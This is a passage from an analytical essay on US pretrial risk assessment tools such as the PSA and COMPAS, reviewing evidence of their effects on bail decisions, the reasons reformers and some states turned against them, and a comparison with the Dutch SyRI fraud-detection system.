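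Officials elsewhere responded to evidence of bias by changing the formula. Minnesota's court system found in 2021 that its tool overestimated risk for some racial groups and underestimated it for others. A 2023 follow-up found that the tool predicted less well for Black and Native American people. According to NAPSA, a committee considered alternatives and chose a revised version that tested as more accurate and free of racial bias. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers found that the scale for missed hearings was miscalibrated by race and sex, and the county adopted a corrected tool. Both places made the kind of repair that many critics had given up on by 2019, at least for bias that a validation study can detect.

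Recent records show that the tools are in routine use in New Mexico and elsewhere. Figures in the Montana Office of Court Administrator's *Missoula* (2026) add up to 1,185 completed PSAs in Missoula during 2025, with little change between quarters. APPR puts the national total at hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, though it promotes the PSA and so has an interest in reporting a large number.

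Kentucky, where DeMichele and colleagues tested the PSA, still uses it statewide. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes 275 employees covering 120 counties, with specialists who calculate the scores. Staff can approve release without calling a judge for many low- and moderate-risk people whose misdemeanour charges are neither violent nor sexual. Everyone else's case goes to a judge, who receives the scores along with the charges and criminal history.

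We cannot tell from these examples whether the national share of courts using a tool has risen or fallen since 2019. The earlier figures don't show a trend either, because one counts people, another jurisdictions and another counties. But the examples do show that courts did not generally abandon the tools. Six years after PJI asked courts to stop using them, Kentucky's staff were still scoring defendants within a day of their arrival in jail.

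## Did the tools deliver what was promised?

Supporters promised that risk scores would let courts jail fewer people without increasing crime, and would reduce racial disparities. Most of the research they relied on tested whether the scores predict rearrests and missed hearings. But a score that predicts well won't help if judges ignore it, or if they would have made the same decisions without it. Researchers had to study what courts did with the scores to find out whether the promised benefits followed.

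### The best case, in simulation

The most optimistic figures come from a simulation published in 2018 by Jon Kleinberg, a co-author of the 2016 proof about fairness, and his colleagues. It compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court. A court could not have achieved both reductions in full, but either one would have come with smaller racial disparities.

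The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants and another releases 90%. Their cases are alike on average, so the extra people the lenient judge releases show roughly how some of those jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

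The algorithm had so much room to improve on the judges because they were inconsistent. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without the inconsistency.

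The headline figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case, whereas real courts give judges a score as advice. The algorithm was a machine-learning model that combined many decision trees, unlike the simple point counts that most courts use. The simulation also assumes that judges want only to prevent missed hearings and rearrests. That is more reasonable here than usual, because the law allowed these judges to consider nothing else. The gains also remained when the researchers allowed for judges who cared about a defendant's job or marriage.

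Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm in the cases where those mistakes occurred improved on the judges alone. Whether it was better to use the algorithm for every decision depended on how much one values avoiding jail compared with avoiding misconduct.

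### Kentucky and Virginia

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared bail decisions in Kentucky before and after the state made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. In the months after the change, according to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. But judges "were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

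The 13 points probably overstate how many people the change got out of jail, since some of those people would have posted bail anyway. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. The early rise faded even though judges were still getting scores in 2016, so the scores alone probably did not cause it. Judges may have responded for a while to the new rules and the attention around them, then gone back to their old habits.

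Virginia had a similar experience with a tool it introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, describes the tool as a national model but reports that judges' use of it was "highly variable" and their opinions of it were divided. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

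Their later research on Virginia, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, with slightly more reoffending. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning them, the increase in reoffending would be larger than estimated.

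When judges in Virginia departed from the tool's advice, the defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, and being Black with longer ones. The judges' discretion may have added to the racial disparity, although some critics had hoped that human discretion would correct a tool's racial bias.

### Fewer people in jail in Mecklenburg County

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, jailed fewer people after it adopted the PSA in June 2014. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) studied 93,950 cases for the research organisation MDRC, with funding from Arnold Ventures. They used the trend from January 2012 to May 2014 to predict what would have happened without the change, then compared the prediction with the actual results. The table shows cases that began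 in December 2014.

| Assessed risk | Money bail, predicted | Money bail, actual | Initially jailed, predicted | Initially jailed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49.6% | 36.4% | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| Moderate | 54.9% | 48.7% | 82.5% | 69.9% |
| High | 51.3% | 47.9% | 80.9% | 73.1% |

This looks like what supporters had promised, with the largest reductions among low-risk people. Missed hearings barely changed. The rate of new charges before trial was higher than predicted for moderate-risk (32% instead of 29%) and high-risk defendants (45% instead of 40%). The county's mix of cases was also changing, so the releases may not have caused that increase.

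But most of the decline in money bail and jailing in Mecklenburg happened when magistrates made the first decision about release after an arrest, before anyone in court had seen a score. Staff calculate the PSA only for people who are then booked into jail, and a judge sees it at a later hearing. Redcross and colleagues found little evidence that judges changed their decisions in response to the PSA.

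A likely explanation is that the county had also trained its staff and encouraged them to assume that most people should go home without paying. That would fit the Pretrial Justice Institute's later view that successful reforms depended on officials' commitment to jailing fewer people. The evaluation is a limited test of risk scores, though. Judges had been seeing scores from a different tool since 2011, so they may have learned little from the PSA. Magistrates may also have released the easier cases, leaving judges with those in which a score was least likely to matter.

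The reforms made little difference to racial disparities. Black and white defendants at the same risk level were about equally likely to get money bail, both before and after the change. Low-risk Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as low-risk white defendants to spend time in jail at first, and that ratio did not change either. These comparisons use the PSA's risk levels without testing them for bias. The PSA rated 18.6% of Black defendants high risk, compared with 9.1% of white defendants, and the study could not show how much of that gap came from bias in the records.

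### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The DMF is the county's decision-making framework, which turns the scores into a recommendation.

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying, and cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the researchers randomly selected half of these hearings. Only in those hearings could the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer see the PSA scores and the recommendation. The researchers then followed the cases in both halves for two years.

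Seeing the scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. People with high scores got cash bail more often, and people with low scores got it less often. The summary gives figures for defendants with a 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity:

| Score of 5 for new crime | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Scores not shown | 58% | 19% | 23% |

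These changes did not lead to measurably better or worse results. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the scores and 27% of cases without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues write that the tool "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. The trial seems to have enrolled about 4,700 cases, which would give a margin of error of around 2.5 percentage points on the difference in new crime, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm. But it would probably have detected a cut as large as the simulation's 24.7%, which in Dane County would have meant a fall from roughly 27% to 20%. The same officials also heard cases with and without scores, so they may have applied what they learned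 from the scores to the cases without them. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among defendants who were released at some point, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The PSA seems to have done better in Kentucky, so its accuracy may vary a lot from place to place.

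The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would miss court or get into new trouble on a signature bond but not with, say, a small cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. If that is right, even a perfect forecast would have been of little use in setting bail.

Among defendants who scored 5, showing the scores moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail changed the behavior of 5% of those moved, then by a rough estimate the switch would prevent trouble in fewer than one case in 100, a benefit the trial was far too small to detect.

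### Did the scores make judges more accurate?

An overall null result could hide better decisions in some cases and worse ones in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data on 1,891 of the same trial's cases, about 40% of the total. They present the results mainly as an illustration of their method.

A decision counted as an error if, for example, someone got a signature bond and then missed court, or got cash bail but would have come to court without it. Only the first kind of error is observable, because we can't see how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

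Random assignment solves this problem. Let q be the share of defendants who would come to court on a signature bond. Because chance decided which hearings had scores, q should be the same in both groups. Some of these people got a signature bond and came to court, and we can count them. Call their share of all cases G. The rest, q − G, got cash bail unnecessarily. If B is the share of all cases in which someone got a signature bond and missed court, the total error rate is:

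B + (q − G)

When we subtract one group's error rate from the other's, q cancels, and the records contain all the remaining quantities. Researchers can therefore tell whether the scores reduced errors, even if they don't know how many errors there were.

The study found that the judge's error rate was about the same with and without the scores for missed hearings, new crime and violent crime.

The scores had little effect on the judge's decisions. The judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it, and in about 75% when the judge could. The share of people given cash bail was 25% in both groups, so the scores slightly changed who got cash bail but not how many people did. This is a reason to be careful with figures on how often judges "follow" a tool. In Mecklenburg, judges' decisions matched the recommendation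 61.5% of the time, but many of those decisions might have been the same without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation automatically. Nobody had tried this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but they could still establish that the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. It would not have significantly reduced the number of signature bonds that ended badly. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly the better choice for anyone who considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a missed hearing. The tool was not clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, produced similarly harsh results from the same information.

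This seems to contradict the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues because the two studies compared different things. The simulation made the algorithm and the judges jail the same number of people. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Much of the tool's harshness may therefore come from the framework local officials chose rather than from the scores, and a more lenient framework might have done better.

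### How judges use the scores

Judges often say they find the scores useful. In a 2019 national survey, 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. But a judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, as well as prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial staff. Hearings there typically lasted about five minutes. Judges had to get through many cases, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and avoid public criticism. Esthappan found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased these pressures. For example, a judge who wants to detain someone can cite the score if it is high and leave it out if it is low.

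If most judges did this most of the time, risk scores would increase jailing. The interviews can't show how common it is, and the evidence from the counties is mixed. Judges in Mecklenburg were more lenient than the recommendation in 24% of all cases and stricter in 14%. The judge in Dane County was also generally more lenient than the tool. But showing a score of 5 there did lead to more cash bail, as Esthappan's account would predict.

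Outside events also influence judges who have a score to consult. Esthappan cites research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that judges were more likely to be harsher than the tool advised after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a violent crime.

Judges sometimes improve decisions by departing from the scores. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority predicted misconduct better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to use relevant details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Requiring judges to always follow the score would therefore prevent some good decisions as well as bad ones.

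### Small effects in either direction

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Some of the older research they review is more favourable. A 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used a tool. If half of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that would be a substantial drop, to about 39%. The odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and places that adopt a tool often adopt other reforms alongside it, as Mecklenburg did. The Dane County trial avoids that problem and found no similar reductions, though it covers only one county and one tool.

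The early promise therefore looks much too optimistic. Jailing can fall when courts use these tools, but there is little good evidence that the scores cause the fall, and the gains in Kentucky mostly faded.

The strongest accusations against the tools don't fit these results well either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges treat the scores as a substitute for thinking, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. A review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools had worsened racial disparities, though few of the studies were high quality. The Dane County results, which came out years after many advocates had turned against the tools, showed no measurable racial harm.

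That is a weak defence of the scores, which can still have unequal error rates by race. When judges change few decisions because of a score, its mistakes do little harm and its correct predictions little good. A court that followed its tool more closely could get more of the benefits that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, but with Dane County's tool and thresholds, it would more likely impose cash bail on people who would have returned to court without it.

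## What drove the reversal?

After 2016, many reformers and some academics turned against the tools, and a few states halted or restricted them. Courts in general kept using them, and Esthappan wrote in 2024 that most courts had one. These three developments may not have had the same cause. Nobody has shown that public trust fell, so the explanations below concern only organisations and governments.

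There are six main possible explanations, and each implies something different about when trust would fall, about open and secret tools, and about which places would stop using their tools.

| Explanation | When support should fall | Which tools should lose support | Where governments should drop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence of error | Soon after damaging studies | Those that tested badly | Where local studies found errors |
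| Secrecy | When people learn that a formula is secret | COMPAS far more than the PSA | Where the maker won't disclose |
| Conflict between fairness measures | After the proofs of 2016 and 2017 | All of them, and judges' own estimates too | Nowhere in particular |
| Reformers' goals | When groups change what they want from reform | All of them | Where reformers have influence and an alternative |
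| Politicisation | When a tool reaches the legislature or the ballot | All of them, however accurate | Where the tool becomes a public issue |
| Bail industry | When a law threatens money bail | Pretrial tools, not sentencing tools | Where bail companies can lobby or force a vote |

### New evidence of error

The simplest explanation, that people found out the tools were biased, only partly fits the timing. Most of the dated changes of position came after ProPublica published *Machine Bias* in May 2016, but the gap was long. Five national defence lawyers' organisations endorsed validated tools a year after the article, and the Pretrial Justice Institute (PJI) kept supporting them until February 2020.

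Most of the evidence also concerned COMPAS, which ProPublica tested in one county, but the groups that changed position rejected pretrial tools in general, including the PSA. The strongest evidence that the PSA does little good, the Dane County trial, came out in 2024, so it could not have persuaded anyone in 2018 or 2020.

Places that found errors in their own tools didn't behave as this explanation predicts either. Minnesota and Allegheny County both repaired their tools and kept using them. Iowa ended its pilot before it had any results.

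It clearly mattered to PJI that many places had adopted a tool without jailing fewer people. But that is evidence about how courts used the scores, and it counts against a tool only for someone whose main aim is to jail fewer people.

### Secrecy

Idaho is the best evidence that secrecy caused the reversal. In March 2019 its House voted unanimously for what MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* called the first bill in the nation to require expansive transparency about such tools. According to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the law stops makers from claiming trade secrecy, opens to the public all the data used to build or validate a pretrial tool, and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. The bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney,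 described in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019) "an Orwellian nightmare" in which people had to trust the tools' promoters.

Even in Idaho, critics objected to bias as well as secrecy. Local television station KTVB reported that the state's American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) backed the bill while testifying that pretrial tools "cannot avoid racial bias".

Secrecy explains the reversal less well outside Idaho. If secrecy drove it, the PSA, which is open, should have drawn much less criticism than COMPAS, which is secret. Mölders (2021), in *Legal Algorithms and Solutionism*, compared assessments of the two tools and found that COMPAS raised problems of fairness, while the PSA raised problems of proper application by officials. Openness may therefore have changed what critics talked about without ending the criticism. Even for COMPAS, the central issue was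 fairness rather than secrecy.

People can also distrust a published formula as if it were secret. During Iowa's debate in 2018, State Representative Gary Worthan complained that legislators were "not privy to the computer program". The program was the PSA, whose published formula is a page or two of addition. Accusations of secrecy, which anyone could make against any tool, may therefore have damaged trust more than actual secrecy did.

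### The conflict between fairness measures

The proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues are a poor explanation for the reversal, even though they came at about the right time and apply to open and secret tools alike. They apply just as much to a judge who estimates risk privately, so they give nobody a reason to prefer judges to algorithms.

The people who understood the proofs best did not generally turn against the tools because of them. Jon Kleinberg went on to publish the most optimistic simulation of what an algorithm could do for bail. After both proofs had appeared, Harvard and MIT researchers wrote to the Massachusetts legislature asking for explicit fairness criteria, a sensible request given that someone has to choose among them. Green did use the mathematics to argue against the tools, but claimed more than it proves.

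The advocacy groups' statements were mainly about biased policing and the records it produces. The proofs probably mattered indirectly, because they showed that no formula could satisfy everyone.

### What reformers wanted

In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson write that bail reform aims to reduce jail populations by locking up fewer poor, low-risk defendants, particularly people from racial minorities. They report that scholars, advocates, journalists and people working in the courts increasingly doubted that risk assessment tools served these goals.

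The seriousness of that doubt depends on what someone thinks is wrong with the criminal justice system. *Racializing Algorithms*, a law review article, distinguishes two outlooks among legal scholars, though it allows that not everyone fits neatly into either. Some think the United States simply locks up too many people, so for them a good tool could help bring the number down and a biased one needs fixing. Others think criminal law has become one of the main ways the government deals with poor and Black people. They have much less reason to want a better tool because, in their view, one that replaces a jail cell with an ankle monitor may just extend the same control.

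This explanation fits the advocates' behaviour well. It predicts that they would reject both open and secret tools, and most of them did. It also matches the reasons they gave, since PJI put racial equity ahead of the technical problems. It explains the delay too, because it takes a few years to learn that a county with a new tool is still jailing as many people as before.

The protests after the killing of George Floyd made bail a bigger public issue, but they can't have started the change. They began in May 2020, more than three months after PJI's reversal and nearly two years after the civil rights coalition's statement.

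Reformers wanted to reduce racial bias and jail populations from the start. The ACLU recommended the tools in 2011 for the first reason, and PJI had promoted them for the second. Their goals seem to have changed less than their view of where the problem lay. In 2011 reformers worried about prejudiced judges, and a formula looked like a remedy. By 2018 they worried about the policing and records that supplied the formula's data. They had also begun to compare the tools with automatic release rules instead of money bail, and a tool that improves on money bail can still be worse than a rule that releases most people.

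This account barely covers the states. The politicians who acted against the tools in Iowa and Alaska mostly feared that too many people would be released.

### Politics in three states

*When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (König and Wenzelburger, 2021) is the most direct study of why governments stopped using the tools. It qualitatively compares three states that had halted or heavily restricted their pretrial tools, drawing on theories of how issues reach the political agenda and how public debate then shapes policy.

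They conclude that politicisation played the central role and that the tools' technical properties and performance mattered less. A tool can spread quietly while only court administrators deal with it. Once it reaches governors and legislators, its opponents publicly connect it with opacity, unfairness and danger. Keeping the existing system then becomes "politically safer", whatever the tool's merits.

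The three states are probably Iowa, Idaho and Alaska, because Wenzelburger and König cite the study when discussing those states in their later work on all 50. The argument can be checked against local records from Iowa and Alaska.

Iowa began to pilot the PSA in four counties in January 2018. By May the legislature had passed a budget bill that would have ended the pilot at once. Worthan told the House he worried about the release of people who commit major crimes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018). Governor Kim Reynolds, a Republican like Worthan, vetoed that part of the bill on 1 June. In her veto message, reprinted in Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018), she praised the PSA as "objective" and "data-driven". But she ordered state agencies to stop taking part at the end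 of the year, and suspended further use until someone had analysed the data.

The new deadline made good evidence impossible, even though it looks like a compromise in favour of evidence. Researchers at Harvard had planned a study that needed four years of data, including two years of a randomised trial. The Arnold Foundation said the deadline left time only for a short evaluation. An official who helped to run the programme in Polk County had so far seen more releases and no spike in violent crime, though a few months is too short to tell. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* reports that judges in Scott County had followed the PSA's recommendation only 35% of the time.

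Nobody knew how well the tool performed, so Iowa's politicians could not have been reacting to its performance. The state has since moved further away from individual assessment. Governor Reynolds signed a law requiring magistrates to set bail at the scheduled amount (Office of the Governor of Iowa, 2026).

Alaska's head of criminal prosecutions said in KTOO's *Judges regain discretion in setting cash bail for many misdemeanors* (2018) that it was the only state to have let a score absolutely control the judge's decision. Judges regained some discretion in mid-2018. By then the wider reform, SB 91, had become very unpopular. Senator Shelly Hughes, one of its original supporters, turned against it and said she had been given false information, including a claim that Texas had gone first. An opinion piece in the Juneau Empire notes that a crime against her son, committed by someone with a long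 record who was out on release, received heavy news coverage.

In 2019 the legislature passed what most people called the SB 91 repeal. Wenzelburger and König overstate what happened when they count Alaska among the states that repealed their tools. *Dan's Dispatch* (2019), a legislator's column in the Wrangell Sentinel, told constituents that the bill kept the tool and made it subject to judges' discretion. Minutes from the Alaska Legislature (2019) support this, showing that the committee that negotiated the final bill worked from wording under which courts "shall consider" the assessment whenever one is available.

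The outcome in Utah was similar. The state repealed its law in early 2021, but Wenzelburger and König note that a compromise later that year ensured that courts would keep using a tool. It is hard to generalise from so few cases, but political conflict seems to weaken a tool's authority more often than it removes the tool.

A serious limitation of König and Wenzelburger's design is that they chose states where the tools had run into trouble. A state can hardly halt a tool by law without involving its politicians, so politicisation was likely to turn up in every case. To find out how often politicisation leads a state to drop a tool, we would also need to study states that kept one after it became controversial. New Jersey may be an example, since its courts kept the PSA through the dispute over gun charges. Idaho is also an odd example of political conflict, since nobody in its House voted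 against the bill.

Their main finding still holds up well in Iowa, where the legislature acted against an open tool within five months, without any results from it. None of the explanations based on accuracy or secrecy would predict that.

### California's vote

California had the largest political fight over risk assessment tools. In 2018 its legislature passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which would have made it the first state to abolish money bail. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* explains that most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone home automatically, while people accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail. Those arrested for less serious felonies could have made their case to a judge, who would have had a risk assessment as advice.

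Many reformers supported the bill until the last stage of negotiations. According to SPUR (2020), a Bay Area policy organisation, late amendments gave judges more discretion to jail people before trial, which led many advocates to oppose the bill. The ACLU's three California chapters were among those that switched. They said in a statement quoted by Capital & Main that the new system could not promise "a substantial reduction in pretrial detention". Bolts' *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* reports that another group, Equal Justice Under Law, withdrew its support because of concerns about the tools themselves.

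Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10 in August 2018, but it never took effect. Bail companies collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law until voters could decide in November 2020. The referendum appeared on the ballot as Proposition 25, and a "yes" vote meant keeping the law.

The California Secretary of State's official voter guide, which includes the *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25* and the case against, shows how broad the opposition was. Alice Huffman, president of the California NAACP, signed the "no" argument alongside the director of a crime victims' group and a retired judge. In it, she wrote that computer models might be good for recommending songs and movies but had hurt communities of colour when used to decide who gets out of jail. The same argument quoted the sheriff of Riverside County, who warned that the law would endanger public safety.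 Huffman also signed a rebuttal that called the new system "computer-based profiling".

A tool can be too harsh on some people and too lenient with others, so both complaints could be true. But they appeal to voters who want opposite things, and both groups could vote "no".

The "yes" side blamed a $2 billion bail industry and pointed to roughly 46,000 Californians who were in jail awaiting trial or sentencing because they couldn't afford bail. On the tools, it replied, "Computer algorithms don't make the decisions, judges do." That was accurate, but it gave up much of the argument that the tools were neutral. If a score appeals to people because it is more objective than a judge, knowing that the judge can ignore it isn't very reassuring.

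Some opponents were uncomfortable with their allies. Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) urged a "no" vote but condemned the bail industry's effort to save the old system. It called for strict legal limits on who could be jailed before trial, mandatory release for most misdemeanours and lower-level felonies, and no risk assessment. According to SPUR, reform groups hoped that defeating SB 10 would open the way to something better.

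Voters rejected the law, with 56% against, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The immediate result suited the bail companies much better than their civil rights allies, because money bail survived and so did the risk assessment tools that many counties were already using.

The vote on Prop. 25 also involved ending money bail, judges' powers to detain, costs to counties and public safety, so the 56% vote against it doesn't show what voters thought of algorithms. Police groups mostly opposed it too. Piedmont Exedra's *What the failure of Prop. 25 means for racial justice in California* (2020) describes the civil rights opponents as "small but vocal", so they may not have swayed many voters, although their arguments took up much of the voter guide.

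### The bail industry's part

Bail companies had an obvious motive, since they lose a customer whenever a defendant is released on a score instead of a bond. If they drove the reversal, opposition should have depended mostly on whether a tool threatened their business, and little on how it worked. That was the pattern in Iowa and California. Worthan, who led the effort against Iowa's pilot, admitted that he had "talked to people in the bail bonds business". Bleeding Heartland, which supported the pilot, reported that one company, Lederman Bail Bonds, had hired lobbyists to oppose it.

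The bail industry also learned to argue like its opponents. Jeffrey Clayton ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group, and his article *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible* (2020) cites Eric Holder, ProPublica and PJI's change of mind. Clayton wrongly claims that the algorithms work just like a map that marks everyone in certain ZIP codes as riskier; the PSA doesn't use addresses at all. His best point is that supporters "cannot have it both ways", because they promoted the scores as science, then defended them by saying that judges could disregard them. A reasonable answer is that medical tests are still scientific even though doctors use judgement in interpreting them. But this defends the scores only as useful advice, and supporters had often promised more.

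The bail industry can't explain why civil rights groups changed position. Harcourt and Holder had made the main arguments before the fight over bail peaked, and the groups that adopted them wanted to put bail companies out of business. The industry also would have had little reason to care about the use of COMPAS at sentencing, where the public dispute began. But it could turn existing criticism into lobbying and a ballot measure. In California, SB 10 would have taken effect despite the advocates' objections without the signatures the industry gathered to put it on the ballot.

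### Two theories of trust

In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement, using numbers to make up for the personal authority they lack. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, quote his remark that scientific objectivity answers "a moral demand for impartiality and fairness".

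This is a very good description of Illinois in the 1920s, when a disgraced parole board turned to Burgess's point count. It also suggests that if a decision rests on the authority of a number, anyone who dislikes the decision has a reason to attack the number. A published score is also easier to attack than a judge's hunch, because people can count its errors. That would help explain why the tools faced so much more scrutiny than the five-minute hearings they were supposed to improve.

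But the theory doesn't explain the timing, since parole boards used scores for decades without a comparable revolt. Hartmann and Wenzelburger also found some evidence of a more ordinary motive when they studied the use of COMPAS in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, through documents and interviews with the people involved. Officials seemed to want a score mainly because it replaced complete uncertainty with a probability. By their own account, the chance to shift blame onto the software mattered much less, though few officials would admit that motive to an interviewer.

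The psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, from 1993, holds that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. Bad events tend to be visible and specific, while good ones often consist of nothing happening, and people give the bad ones more weight. Trust in risk scores is very vulnerable to this because, as Burgess said of parole in 1936, newspapers report the failures and never the successes. Newspapers will also run a pair of mugshots with the wrong scores under them.

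Slovic's principle fits the politicians better than the organisations. Several advocacy groups took years to change their minds, and NAPSA responded to the criticism by supporting the tools more firmly. The principle also applies to judges, because they too release people who go on to commit crimes. It therefore can't by itself explain why a state would trust judges over scores. It is also mainly a claim about how individuals' trust changes, which a single public survey from 2018 can't test.

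### Ranking the explanations

The strongest explanation is that reformers came to understand the problem differently. This explains the reversal in the most organisations, their rejection of open tools and the delay after 2016. The organisations' stated reasons are on record, but it is an inference that those reasons caused the reversal, since organisations also respond to their members, funders and allies, and describe their motives in flattering terms.

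Politicisation ranks second among the causes overall and first for the states. König and Wenzelburger's study directly supports it as a cause, and Iowa's decision to stop before the data were in is hard to explain any other way. Political conflict usually leaves a tool in place with less authority, but this is an inference from a handful of cases.

New evidence of error ranks third, mostly because of one article. *Machine Bias* gave later critics, from civil rights groups to the bail lobby, an example to cite. Harcourt, Starr and Holder had already made much of the argument, so opposition would probably have grown without the article, but more slowly, though this is a guess.

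The bail industry ranks fourth among the causes. Its role in forcing California's referendum is well documented, and its influence in Iowa is likely but less well documented. Secrecy ranks fifth. It clearly led to Idaho's law and much of the anger at COMPAS, but what happened to the PSA suggests that openness from the start would not have prevented the reversal. The conflict between fairness measures ranks last. It changed how researchers think about fairness, but there is little sign that it changed many organisations' or legislators' minds about the tools.

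## Have other official algorithms lost trust in the same way?

After reformers turned against risk scores, American courts mostly kept using them. Some other official algorithms fared much worse. Dutch judges struck down the law behind a system for detecting welfare fraud, England dropped a formula for grading exams within days, and Australia cancelled the debts from an automated welfare scheme. But lenders still rely on credit scores, and forecasters increasingly use AI to predict hurricanes.

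### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let Dutch government bodies link their records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government promised more efficient checks and estimated that welfare fraud cost between €500 million and €1 billion. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. People got points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. If someone's total passed a cutoff, analysts checked the case and could issue a "risk report", which the government could keep for two years without telling the person.

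Several civil society groups and two writers sued in March 2018 and won in February 2020, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The judges accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion into people's lives. But the government would not disclose the indicators or the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. They also could not rule out bias against poor people and immigrants, which was a concern because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges held that the law violated the right to private life and had no binding effect.

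The judges did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. It is unclear how many people were affected, though the government had launched only five projects since 2015. Secrecy was decisive in this case, though it was only a minor cause of the reversal over American risk scores. The black-box critique had failed for Eric Loomis but worked for the Dutch claimants, partly because they challenged the law itself and did not have to show that a score had changed anyone's treatment.

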